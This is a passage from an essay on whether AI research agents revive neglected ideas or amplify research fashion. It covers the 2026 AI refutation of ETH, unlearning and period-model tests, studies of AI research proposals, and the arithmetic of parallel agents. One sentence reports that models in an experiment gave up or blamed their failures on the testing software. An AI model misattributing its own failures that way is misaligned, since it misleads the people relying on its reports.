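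His co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written down his own reasons for such beliefs about two years before the refutation. He published the note, although it was out of date, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. He called this "not mathematical evidence", and beyond it he mostly had his own opinion. He wished for something like the Cook–Levin theorem, which makes a fast algorithm for SAT hard to believe in because it shows that one would give fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems. He had no comparable argument for ETH. The case against neural networks in 2000 also relied heavily on a disappointing record.

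On October 16, 2026, one of Anthropic's internal research models found an algorithm that refutes ETH. The model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) without human input, according to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, and Anthropic's paper appeared a day later. The two companies' models reached similar results independently.

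OpenAI's algorithm handles $n$ variables and $m$ conditions of any fixed length in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \,\log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The first factor hardly matters. ETH would require the exponent in the second to be at least a fixed fraction $c$ of $n$. Here the fraction is $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, apart from a constant, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. No fixed $c$ works, so both hypotheses are false. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound.

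The fraction shrinks very slowly. With the constant ignored and logarithms taken to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. No computer could store an input that large. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the programs people already use to solve such problems. He still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

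The theoretical consequences are also limited. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the results derived from ETH have lost their support but may still be true. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

People may have failed to refute ETH because they believed it, or because the refutation was too hard for them. Within two days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler proofs. This gives some support to the first explanation, since the argument was within the reach of human experts once they knew it existed. But following a proof is much easier than finding one, and the many failed attempts that Gasarch mentions suggest that plenty of people had looked for better algorithms. Both explanations are probably partly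 right. Either way, the models refuted ETH despite being trained on a literature that treated it as almost certainly true.

AI systems overturned other accepted beliefs in the same month. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A simple method takes time proportional to $n^2$, and researchers commonly believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. Anthropic's AI lowered it to 1.9992. For the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent went from 3 to 2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers. These improvements are tiny, but the conjectures had ruled out any reduction in the exponent. The models also confirmed one of Gasarch's beliefs, when OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. With three beliefs refuted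 and one confirmed, he scored himself "1-for-4".

Recent progress on matrix multiplication did not overturn an accepted idea. The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps, and decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Computational Complexity lists a method with an exponent of $2.25 + \epsilon$, for any $\epsilon > 0$, among the results from OpenAI's October release. Many researchers expected the exponent to reach 2 eventually, and a faster method does not by itself contradict that.

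### Does checkable proof explain the independence?

Machine-checked proof largely explains why experts changed their minds so fast. Fortnow had not verified the refutation himself when he wrote that it was safe to regard ETH as dead. Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on what anyone thinks of the theorem, whereas a conference reviewer in 2000 could mark down a paper on neural networks because the topic was out of favor. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's version of the ETH result and found it correct.

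Machine checking can't be the whole explanation, because some of the October results first appeared without it. One was a proof that a computer with very little memory can solve any problem without random choices that it can solve with them. OpenAI later added a Lean version. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), by Fortnow, discusses such results, which are hard to check in Lean because it requires proof even of facts no expert would question, such as that a few simple operations on strings of bits don't take long. For the unit distance problem, mathematicians endorsed the disproof after studying it themselves. Timothy Gowers told colleagues that he would have accepted it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, had a human submitted it.

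So the more important condition is that mathematics has proofs, which a person or a computer can check easily. This may also help a model while it searches, because it can check its own argument for gaps and discard it if it finds one, without having to judge whether experts would consider the goal realistic. This could plausibly explain how the models departed from the consensus, but it has not been established.

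Several of the beliefs were also unusual in that a single result could refute them. ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm of a certain kind exists, so finding one would disprove it. Similarly, a single arrangement of points can disprove a conjectured limit by beating it. "Kernel methods are a better bet than neural networks" is a vaguer claim, about prospects, and no single result in 2000 could have refuted it. A network that made slightly fewer mistakes on handwritten digits would not have changed most people's minds, and machine learning generally lacks tests that are both easy to run and decisive.

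People also still chose the questions, at least in OpenAI's October release, where the models received a list of problems. Problems get onto such a list because somebody considers them important, so neglected research directions are less likely to appear. These results show that AI systems can reach unpopular answers to popular questions, but it is much less clear whether they would choose neglected questions themselves.

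### Tests that hide the answer

A current model can't simply report what it would have done in 2000, because its training data shows that neural networks later succeeded. One way around this is to remove a known result from a model and then ask the model to derive it again, as *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes. The experimenter must also remove everything that gives the result away, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and indirect chains of reasoning. The experimenter must then check that the knowledge is gone, since a model can learn to avoid a subject and still recall it after a little prompting or retraining.

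Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, turned the proposal into an experiment with 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they trained a model to stop revealing it by rewarding only answers that were readable and disclosed nothing about it. After this unlearning, the models revealed nothing about the target algorithm in 90% to 96% of answers to test questions.

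The models then had to solve a programming task that called for the missing algorithm. They could run code, and a solution counted only if it passed every test within a time limit. After a failure, a second copy of the model commented on what had gone wrong. The models got either no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a step-by-step description in words. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level.

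| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms, in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.*

Without hints, the models never recovered nine of the 20 algorithms. They recovered 11 of the 12 rated 2 or 3 on a programming site's difficulty scale, and none of the six rated 4 or more. Gemma reinvented Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of its attempts. No model reinvented Strassen's 1969 method, the first to improve on schoolbook matrix multiplication, though Gemma programmed it in 88% of attempts when given a step-by-step description.

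The comments after failed attempts are particularly relevant to the rescue prediction. Without them, the models wrote less in each round, and some gave up or attributed their failures to the testing software. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking received comments, its success rate rose from 20.5% to 30.1%, and to 36.6% when a stronger model wrote them. But it recovered ten algorithms in all three conditions, so persistence helped it reach solutions it could already find but did not extend its range.

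In a milder version of the test, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Across four models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The name seems to help the models recall the method, so an overlooked idea with no familiar name might be harder for them to reach, although they still solved 92.5% of the tasks at least once.

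Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent, because some knowledge probably survived the unlearning. The tasks also included information that real inventors don't get. One asked for a shortest-path algorithm with running time $O(N^2)$, which revealed that such an algorithm exists and how fast it is. But the limit isn't firm, because unlearning can also damage other abilities. Gemma's score on a mathematics contest fell from 82% to 46% after it unlearned one of the algorithms. The models' success with detailed hints shows that they could still write the programs, but not that their ability to invent was intact.

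A greater problem is that the unlearned models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the systems that produced the October results. A model's failure to reinvent Strassen's method is poor evidence about what a system that lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25 can do. The experiment also tests whether a model can invent a method, whereas reviving neural networks in 2000 required someone to judge that an existing method deserved more work.

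### Models that stop at a past date

Another approach is to train a model only on old text, so that it has no later knowledge to forget. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposed using such models to test scientific invention. For example, he suggests training a model on text up to 1989 and seeing whether it can reinvent later ideas such as the web, quantum computing or the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models.

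The available models are a long way from this. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention related projects such as Machina Mirabilis, a physics model with a pre-1900 cutoff. They hope to test whether models like theirs can anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 patent.

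The nearest thing so far to a test of invention is a programming experiment. Levine and colleagues showed models with no knowledge of digital computers a few examples of Python code and asked for new programs, allowing 100 attempts at each. The models solved a few of the problems, and larger models did better. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but it is very far from research.

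Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep later information out of the training data. Despite a filter for anachronisms, the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can come from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert them, because it sometimes produces text that isn't on the page. Older software avoids that problem but makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.

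### What a kernel-era test would need

A test of the two predictions would give a model the knowledge, data and computers of about 2000 and let it decide what to work on. It could run like this:

1. Train a model on text up to the end of 1996 and save a copy. Continue training the original on text up to the end of 2000.
2. Give both versions the same datasets from the period, such as the MNIST digits, and the same budget for experiments, equal to what a laboratory in 2000 could have afforded.
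3. Ask each version to find better ways for computers to learn from examples, without naming any method.
4. Over many runs, record how much of the budget goes to neural networks, to kernel methods and to everything else.

If the 2000 version gave neural networks a larger share of its budget than the field did at the time, that would suggest automated researchers revive neglected ideas, while a smaller share would suggest they reinforce research fashion. The field's share could be estimated by counting conference papers. A model that spread its budget evenly over every idea would also appear to favor neural networks, so the count should include directions that did not later succeed, such as artificial life.

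The 1996 version is included to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of fashion. By 1996 SVMs already existed, but neural networks had not yet fallen out of favor. Over the next four years the measured performance of the two methods stayed close, while opinion changed a great deal. If the later version gave neural networks a much smaller share than the earlier one did, the difference would mostly reflect opinion. Evans has suggested this kind of branching, in which one training run produces models for several dates, to save money.

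Matching the computing power of the period would be easy. A desktop computer in 2000 performed roughly a billion arithmetic operations a second, or about $3 \times 10^{16}$ in a year, and a current graphics chip can do that many in minutes. The limit on computing would have to be strict, however, because the big plain networks of 2010 would have needed years on the older machines. A fair measure of success would be something like the 2003 convolutional network of Simard and colleagues, and it would be unreasonable to expect the model to produce AlexNet.

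Leakage would be much more serious here than for talkie. A stray fact about the United Nations has little bearing on whether a 1930 model can invent a helicopter, but one sentence about the triumph of deep learning would spoil the kernel-era test. The MNIST web page, for example, lists results from 1998 beside much later ones, so it would reveal the answer to any model whose builders dated the page by its oldest entries. Even with perfect dating, a subtler bias would remain, because people preserve what they later come to care about. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future". Neural-network papers from the 1990s are probably easier to find today than equally obscure papers on ideas that failed, so a model might overestimate how prominent they were.

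The amount of text needed is another obstacle. Evans estimates that a modern model might need 50 trillion words, roughly 200 times talkie's training set. He thinks much of the best scientific material from 1990 survives, and most of what is missing is casual writing like that on social media. To fill the gap, he suggests training a weak model on the authentic text and having it write paraphrases to train a stronger model. This keeps out later knowledge but adds no new facts. It could also repeat the period's majority view thousands of times, which would bias the test toward amplification.

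A period model would probably be a poor programmer as well. Evans proposes that old models could hand some tasks to current ones, so a modern system might write the code for the experiments. But when building a neural network, that system might use starting weights or a training rule that nobody knew in 2000, and the network would then perform better than it should. The experimenters would have to restrict the system to methods published by that time. The training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant needs similar care. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and after this training an early version of talkie answered in the list format of modern web articles. A grader trained on the later history of machine learning could pass on its research preferences in the same way.

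In a simpler version without experiments, researchers could give the 2000 model short, anonymous research proposals, some for neural networks and some for kernel methods, and ask which deserve funding. This would test only the model's judgment, but the field's mistake was one of judgment. In either version, the model would first have to show that it is competent, perhaps by reproducing a known advance of the 1990s, such as the use of shifted training images to improve SVMs. Otherwise, a preference for kernel methods might mean only that the model couldn't assess the evidence and repeated the most common opinion in its training text.

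## Which research ideas AI systems propose

When people ask AI systems for new research ideas, the proposals resemble one another more than human papers in the same area do. They also stay closer to the literature the system started from and rely heavily on combining existing methods. The evidence on proposals therefore favors the prediction that automated researchers would reinforce research fashion. But most of it comes from small or older models given generic instructions, and some of the measures give higher scores to ideas that agree with the field, which makes them a poor guide to neglected ideas.

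### How a model could inherit a consensus

A language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Training adjusts it to minimize

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and a model does best on this measure when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in 2000, 90% of the papers proposing a new classifier used kernels and 10% used neural networks. A model that learned only from those papers would propose neural networks about 10% of the time. That would reproduce the fashion without strengthening it.

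The fashion can get stronger when the model generates text. Users often set a "temperature" $T$ below 1, which makes likely outputs more likely by replacing each probability $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/T} / \sum_j p_j^{1/T}$. At $T = 0.6$, a common setting, the share of neural networks falls from 10% to 2.5%.

Preference training can have a similar effect. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and in a standard version of the method the ideal result is

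$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the rating of answer $y$ and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stick to the old one. If raters like familiar-sounding proposals better by just $\beta$, the odds of an unfamiliar one fall by a factor of 2.7, and the 10% becomes 4%. Together with the lower temperature, it becomes 0.5%. Real models write a proposal token by token instead of making a single choice, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. Tests of research ideas generally use finished models, which hides how much of any narrowing comes from preference training.

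All of these probabilities also depend on the prompt. A model that rarely proposes neural networks when asked for a good classifier may propose them often when asked for an approach the field has given up on.

### Famous papers come to mind first

The papers a system starts from also shape its ideas, and language models tend to recall highly cited ones. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in from memory. Among the suggested papers that actually existed, the median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias remained after adjustments for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

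In a larger experiment covering all of science, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. Only about 43% of the suggestions matched a paper in a large database. Of those that did, about 90% were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate in the human reference lists. GPT-4o's suggestions had more citations even than an equal number of the most cited references in each human list, so the difference wasn't just a result of the model recalling only the best-known references. The suggestions also underrepresented papers from before 2000, which would make them less useful to anyone hoping to revive an old idea,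 but they were about as relevant to the subject as the human references.

Other evidence suggests that models from different companies prefer the same papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports a test in which models chose a few papers to cite from a set of real ones. The experimenters hid identifying details so that the models could not tell which papers were famous. The preferences followed one pattern across models and vendors, which the papers' titles and abstracts largely explained. Experts who chose from the same papers showed no such shared pattern. Mixing several models still left more than half of the excess concentration. The test covered a single topic, but it bears directly on whether a field could get variety by buying its automated researchers from several companies.

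These results all concern what a system recalls or chooses, but a search engine can change the options it chooses from. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that people who used Bing Chat, an early AI search tool, discovered references with fewer citations than before. Scientists who wrote with language models also seemed to cite a more diverse literature. People still decided what to cite, so these findings don't contradict the evidence of bias in the models' own recall, but they suggest that a good search tool could correct some of that bias.

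### A comparison across 155 research areas

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports the broadest test of the ideas themselves. Tang and Yang used papers' reference lists to identify 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. In each run, they gave a system the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked it for a new idea. The test produced 219,655 usable ideas.

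Tang and Yang combined five language models with five agent frameworks, which are programs that lead a model through a series of steps. Every framework prompted the model for a novel idea, and the simplest did nothing else. AI Scientist had the model criticize and revise its own proposal, and ResearchAgent had it develop a problem, a method and an experiment in turn. Agent Laboratory simulated a conversation between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", while Co-Scientist ran a tournament between hypotheses. All except the simplest could search for more papers, but only those available at the time of the starting set.

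To compare ideas with papers, Tang and Yang reduced each to its research question and method, and a separate model turned that text into a list of numbers $e$ of length 1, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so $1 - e_x \cdot e_y$ measures how far apart two ideas are. They used four measures:

- Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area, $\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - e_i \cdot e_j)$. The human comparison uses the starting papers from the same area.
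- Distance from the starting papers is $1 - e_x \cdot c$, where $c$ is the average embedding of the five papers, scaled to length 1. The human comparison uses later papers that cite at least one of the five.
- Coverage of next-year keywords is $|K \cap F| / |F|$. Here $F$ is the most frequent tenth of keywords in the field's papers a year later, and $K$ is the set of keywords in the ideas.
- Neighbors' citations stand in for impact, because an unpublished idea has no citations of its own. The score averages $\log(1 + \text{citations})$ over the 20 most similar human papers, after subtracting the mean for each paper's area and year.

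| Measure | All AI ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4 ideas | Human papers compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Distance from starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Next-year keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Neighbors' citations | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

*Results from Tang and Yang. GPT-5.4 worked from a small sample of papers from 2022, which is one reason why its keyword coverage and that of the matching human papers are both low.*

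The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, a modest difference that held in 11 of the 12 fields. The exception was mathematics, where the AI ideas were slightly more varied, by 0.008, but still stayed closer to their starting papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so using several models closes only about a third of the gap with the human papers.

The gap in distance is larger, but the comparison favors the human papers. The AI systems received five papers on one topic and had to build on them. A human paper needed to cite only one of the five, perhaps in passing, and could be about something else.

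Instructions also made a difference. When a model simply answered one request, its ideas had an average distance of 0.265 from the starting papers. With Agent Laboratory, whose instructions called for something "unlike anything seen before", the average was 0.382, not far below the human 0.410. Yet Agent Laboratory's ideas had the lowest breadth of any framework, 0.541, meaning they often moved away from the starting papers in the same direction. This may be because its instructions told the model to specify machine-learning models and datasets in every plan, even in fields such as ecology.

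Four of the five models are small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model, accounts for about 1% of the runs. Its ideas were the narrowest of all, although the papers nearest to them had about as many citations as the human follow-up papers. This result is weak evidence about today's strongest systems, but it gives no reason to expect that a more capable model will automatically propose a wider range of ideas.

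About 90% of the proposals contained a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new research question. The shortage of new questions matters less for the kernel-era case, because researchers in 2000 already wanted computers to recognize digits and objects and needed a different method to do so.

### Agreement with the field is an ambiguous score

Tang and Yang treat coverage of the next year's keywords as alignment with the research frontier, so their measure rewards proposing whatever many people go on to study. A popular topic need not be a promising one. In 1999, for example, kernels and support vector machines would have been among the most frequent keywords of the following year. A system that proposed yet another kernel would have scored well, while one that proposed large neural networks would have scored badly because that idea was neglected.

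Scoring an idea by its neighbors' citations has the same defect, because ideas near well-cited papers score high and few people cite papers in a neglected area. The score predicts citations only weakly even for human papers, where its rank correlation with a paper's own citations is 0.155. The gap between 0.492 and 0.387 corresponds to about 10% fewer citations. Tang and Yang describe it as 21.3%, but that is the percentage difference between the logarithms of the citation counts.

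Keyword coverage can be a misleading measure of how well a system predicts the direction of research. Simple prompting, which strayed least from the starting papers, covered 33.1% of the next year's keywords, while Agent Laboratory, which strayed most, covered 25.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest coverage of any model, at 36.3%, but it was also the smallest model and is unlikely to be the best predictor.

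A low score could therefore be a sign of independence, but the other two measures make that unlikely here. If a system were exploring neglected territory, its ideas should cover few fashionable keywords but lie far from the starting papers and from one another. The AI ideas lay close to the starting papers and to one another. They look like small modifications of those papers, which is neither fashionable nor independent. Nonsense could also score high on distance and breadth, so somebody has to read unusual proposals to find out whether they are any good.

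### Proposals that no human paper shares

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the papers that people published in the first eight months of 2026. The agents wrote their proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which are learned simulations of an environment.

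A language model summarized each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a proposal and a human paper agreed under each heading. Rare agreements count for more, with a weight of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under that heading. Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28.3% share a problem with another paper but only 4.0% share an approach, so agreement on the approach counts about two and a half times as much.

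On this measure the agents reached 18% of the human level. The human level is itself low, since the 2026 papers matched one another's ideas only 11% to 14% of the time. For the papers they cited, the agents reached 26% of the human level. Populations up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. The agents' ideas usually matched people's more often on problems and motivations than on approaches.

Zhong and colleagues say that matching few human ideas doesn't by itself mean a model's ideas are poor. Across the models they tested, more matching was not a sign of better ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

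Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other. Among the proposals, those without a counterpart looked weaker than those with one.

| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with an AI counterpart | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| AI proposals with a human counterpart | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
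| Human papers without a counterpart | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals without a counterpart | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

*Average reviewer scores out of 100, from Zhong and colleagues.*

The overall ratings hardly depend on whether a document had a counterpart, but expected success does. Reviewers put the expected success of AI proposals without a counterpart 26 points below that of the comparable human papers. For AI proposals with a counterpart, the gap was 15 points.

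Reviewers gave slightly higher scores for expected success to human papers without an AI counterpart than to those with one. This is evidence against an objection that a defender of the agents could raise, that reviewers share the field's prejudices and mark down unusual ideas, just as experts in 2000 would have given neural networks a low chance of success. The evidence is imperfect, because a paper that no agent anticipated may still be quite conventional by human standards. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the AI proposals came from a machine, so the test was only partly blind.

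The comparison also has a more serious bias. The human papers describe ideas that someone pursued to publication, and most bad ideas never get that far. The proposals went through no such filter. All of these scores are predictions, since nobody carried out the proposals.

So the average proposal outside the human record is probably less promising, rather than an overlooked opportunity. The prediction that AI will rescue neglected ideas could still hold if there are a few exceptions and someone can find them without much effort. Individual scores varied widely. One reviewer gave 75 to an unmatched proposal for describing the situations in a world model as recurring topics, and thought a human had written it. A published paper on detecting sabotage by AI research agents got 25, and its reviewer guessed that a machine had written it. The review included only 48 unmatched proposals, too few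 to show how often a really good one turns up.

### A preference for combining existing methods

The kind of idea matters as well as its quality. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. They used a language model to infer the few earlier papers that had most directly shaped each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each model to propose an idea.

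Chen and colleagues classified each idea by its motivation and its method. The motivation could be a contradiction, a missing explanation, an overly narrow assumption, missing evidence, a risk of failure, a shortage of resources, or a "bridge opportunity", meaning separate lines of work that someone could connect. The method could be to extend earlier work to new conditions, make it more reliable, derive something formally, measure something systematically, build a system, search for a better solution, or synthesize existing approaches.

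People spread their ideas over all these categories. The models concentrated on connecting things:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge motivation, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Synthesis method, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Bridge motivation, machine learning only | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Synthesis method, machine learning only | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |

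*Shares of ideas in two categories, from Chen and colleagues.*

To compare whole distributions, Chen and colleagues computed $\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|$, where $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of human and AI ideas in category $c$. This is the fraction of AI ideas that would have to change category to match the human distribution. For motivations, even the most humanlike model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.348, which is more than a third of its ideas. Sloppiness alone doesn't explain the gap. The annotating model judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas to be slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones, but 58.7% of Sonnet's machine-learning ideas were still about building a bridge.

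The task itself encourages bridging, since anyone given six papers and asked for one idea will be tempted to combine them. The original prompt also described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas". When Chen and colleagues tried a more neutral wording with two models, the share of bridge motivations fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models produced bridge motivations more often when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, and when allowed to reason at length before answering. Reasoning raised the share for Qwen3-8B from 50% to 71%.

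The researchers extracted the human ideas by asking a language model for each paper's innovation and its *departure* from earlier work. This may also have biased the comparison by making human ideas look less like combinations than they were, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one main action, that action was "integrate" for 34% of the ideas from two representative models and 2% of the human ones, and "replace" for 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of the human ones.

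Zhong and colleagues give an example of the same difference. Some large models contain many "experts", only a few of which process each token, and loading experts from slower memory takes time. A human paper proposed retraining the part that chooses the experts so that it reuses recent ones. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and added a system that predicts which experts it will need. Another proposal from the same AI matched the human approach, so that AI can propose such changes, though it tends not to.

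Better instructions can also spread proposals out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, first asked a model to suggest one direction for each of 24 researchers, based on a short biography and their paper titles. Two pairs of researchers received nearly the same idea. In a larger test with 95 AI researchers, the team wrote detailed profiles and generated several candidates for each person. It then chose among them by the score

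$$A(r, d) - \lambda \max_{d'} \text{sim}(d, d')$$

where $A$ is how well direction $d$ suits researcher $r$, and the second term penalizes similarity to the closest direction already chosen for someone else. The average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbor fell from 0.704 to 0.608, with almost no loss of fit compared with simply choosing each person's best candidate. The method keeps suggestions apart from one another. It doesn't steer any of them toward neglected work, and a group of researchers could all receive different ideas about kernels. How teams of agents spread out when they work side by side is a separate matter.

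### Would recombination have found neural networks in 2000?

A tendency to combine existing ideas would not by itself have kept an AI system from arriving at the record-setting plain networks of 2010 or AlexNet. Both were largely combinations of existing parts, and once the hardware was available, someone could have built either by putting the right parts together.

The models' choice of concepts to combine is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues say the models usually take a prominent technical concept and combine it with something closely related. In-context learning and agents built from language models, both very popular at the time, were among the concepts that the models used far more than people did. In 2000 the prominent concept was the kernel, so the same approach would probably have produced kernels designed for images, SVMs combined with Bayesian networks, and SVMs that worked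 on features from a small neural network. The last of these would have kept neural networks in use, but only to supply features to SVMs, the method that neural networks later displaced.

The people who did most for neural networks proposed replacing or dropping standard methods. Bengio and LeCun wanted to replace hand-designed features with learned ones. Simard and colleagues discarded most of the usual training tricks, and Cireşan and colleagues left out the layer-by-layer training that others thought deep networks needed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI models proposed replacements about a tenth as often as people did.

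An AI system that wrote ten times as many proposals as the whole field would suggest about as many replacements for existing methods as the field does, even though they would be a smaller share of its proposals. But they would be hard to find among ten times as many proposals of other kinds, and they might not be the right replacements. An automated researcher in 2000, left to its defaults, would probably have proposed "train a much larger neural network" somewhere in its output, since the idea was already in the literature, alongside hundreds of improvements to SVMs.

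## What many AI researchers do when they work in parallel

An unpopular proposal achieves nothing until some agent takes it up and keeps working on it. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a project in which the company and two partners set thousands of agents to work in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. Running many agents may not be enough to revive unpopular proposals, because in experiments, agents that choose their own directions tend to choose similar ones. People can fairly easily get them to explore more varied directions, which has sometimes improved the results a great deal and sometimes not at all. Even with most of the available remedies, agents would probably still drop a direction that starts badly, as plain neural networks did on the computers of the 1990s.

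### The arithmetic of parallel search

Suppose each researcher independently picks a certain direction with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $N$ researchers tries it is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

For a human field with $N = 100$ and $q = 0.1\%$, this is 9.5%. If 10,000 automated researchers with the same $q$ replace the humans, the chance rises above 99.99%. But if each is a hundred times less likely to pick the direction ($q = 0.001\%$), the chance is 9.5% again. For small $q$ the formula is close to $1-e^{-qN}$, which depends only on $qN$, the expected number of researchers on the direction, so a workforce a hundred times larger makes up for a hundredfold drop in $q$.

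This favors the rescue prediction, because a hundredfold drop is large. For proposals to replace an existing method, the drop from people to AI models was only about tenfold. If $q$ were a tenth of the human level and there were a hundred times as many researchers, the chance in the example would rise from 9.5% to 63%.

The result depends on generous assumptions, though. If $q$ is zero, adding agents won't help. An exact zero is rare, because a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability. But if $q$ is one in a billion, 10,000 agents have only a 0.001% chance of trying the direction. Changing the prompt then helps far more than adding agents.

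The formula also assumes that agents choose independently, but copies of one model share their judgments. In the extreme case, all copies of a model choose the same direction, so 10,000 agents built from five models make only five independent choices. At $q = 0.1\%$, the chance that at least one agent tries the direction is then 0.5% instead of more than 99.99%. The average number of agents on the direction is still ten, but about 199 times in 200 no agent tries it, and otherwise 2,000 do. Real agents are somewhere between full independence and this extreme, since the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

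Finally, one attempt may not be enough. Suppose the direction needs 20 researchers at once. If 10,000 agents choose independently and an average of ten pick it, the chance that 20 or more do is about one in 300. Longer projects are also less likely to be finished. If the idea needs 30 days of work and each agent has a 10% chance of giving up each day, an agent that starts has only a 4% chance of finishing. With an average of ten agents picking the idea, at least one will almost certainly start, but the chance that at least one finishes is about 35%.

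Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, use a formula that counts directions instead of agents. If $G$ out of $K$ directions are good, and the agents test $C$ different ones without knowing which are promising, the chance that they include a good one is

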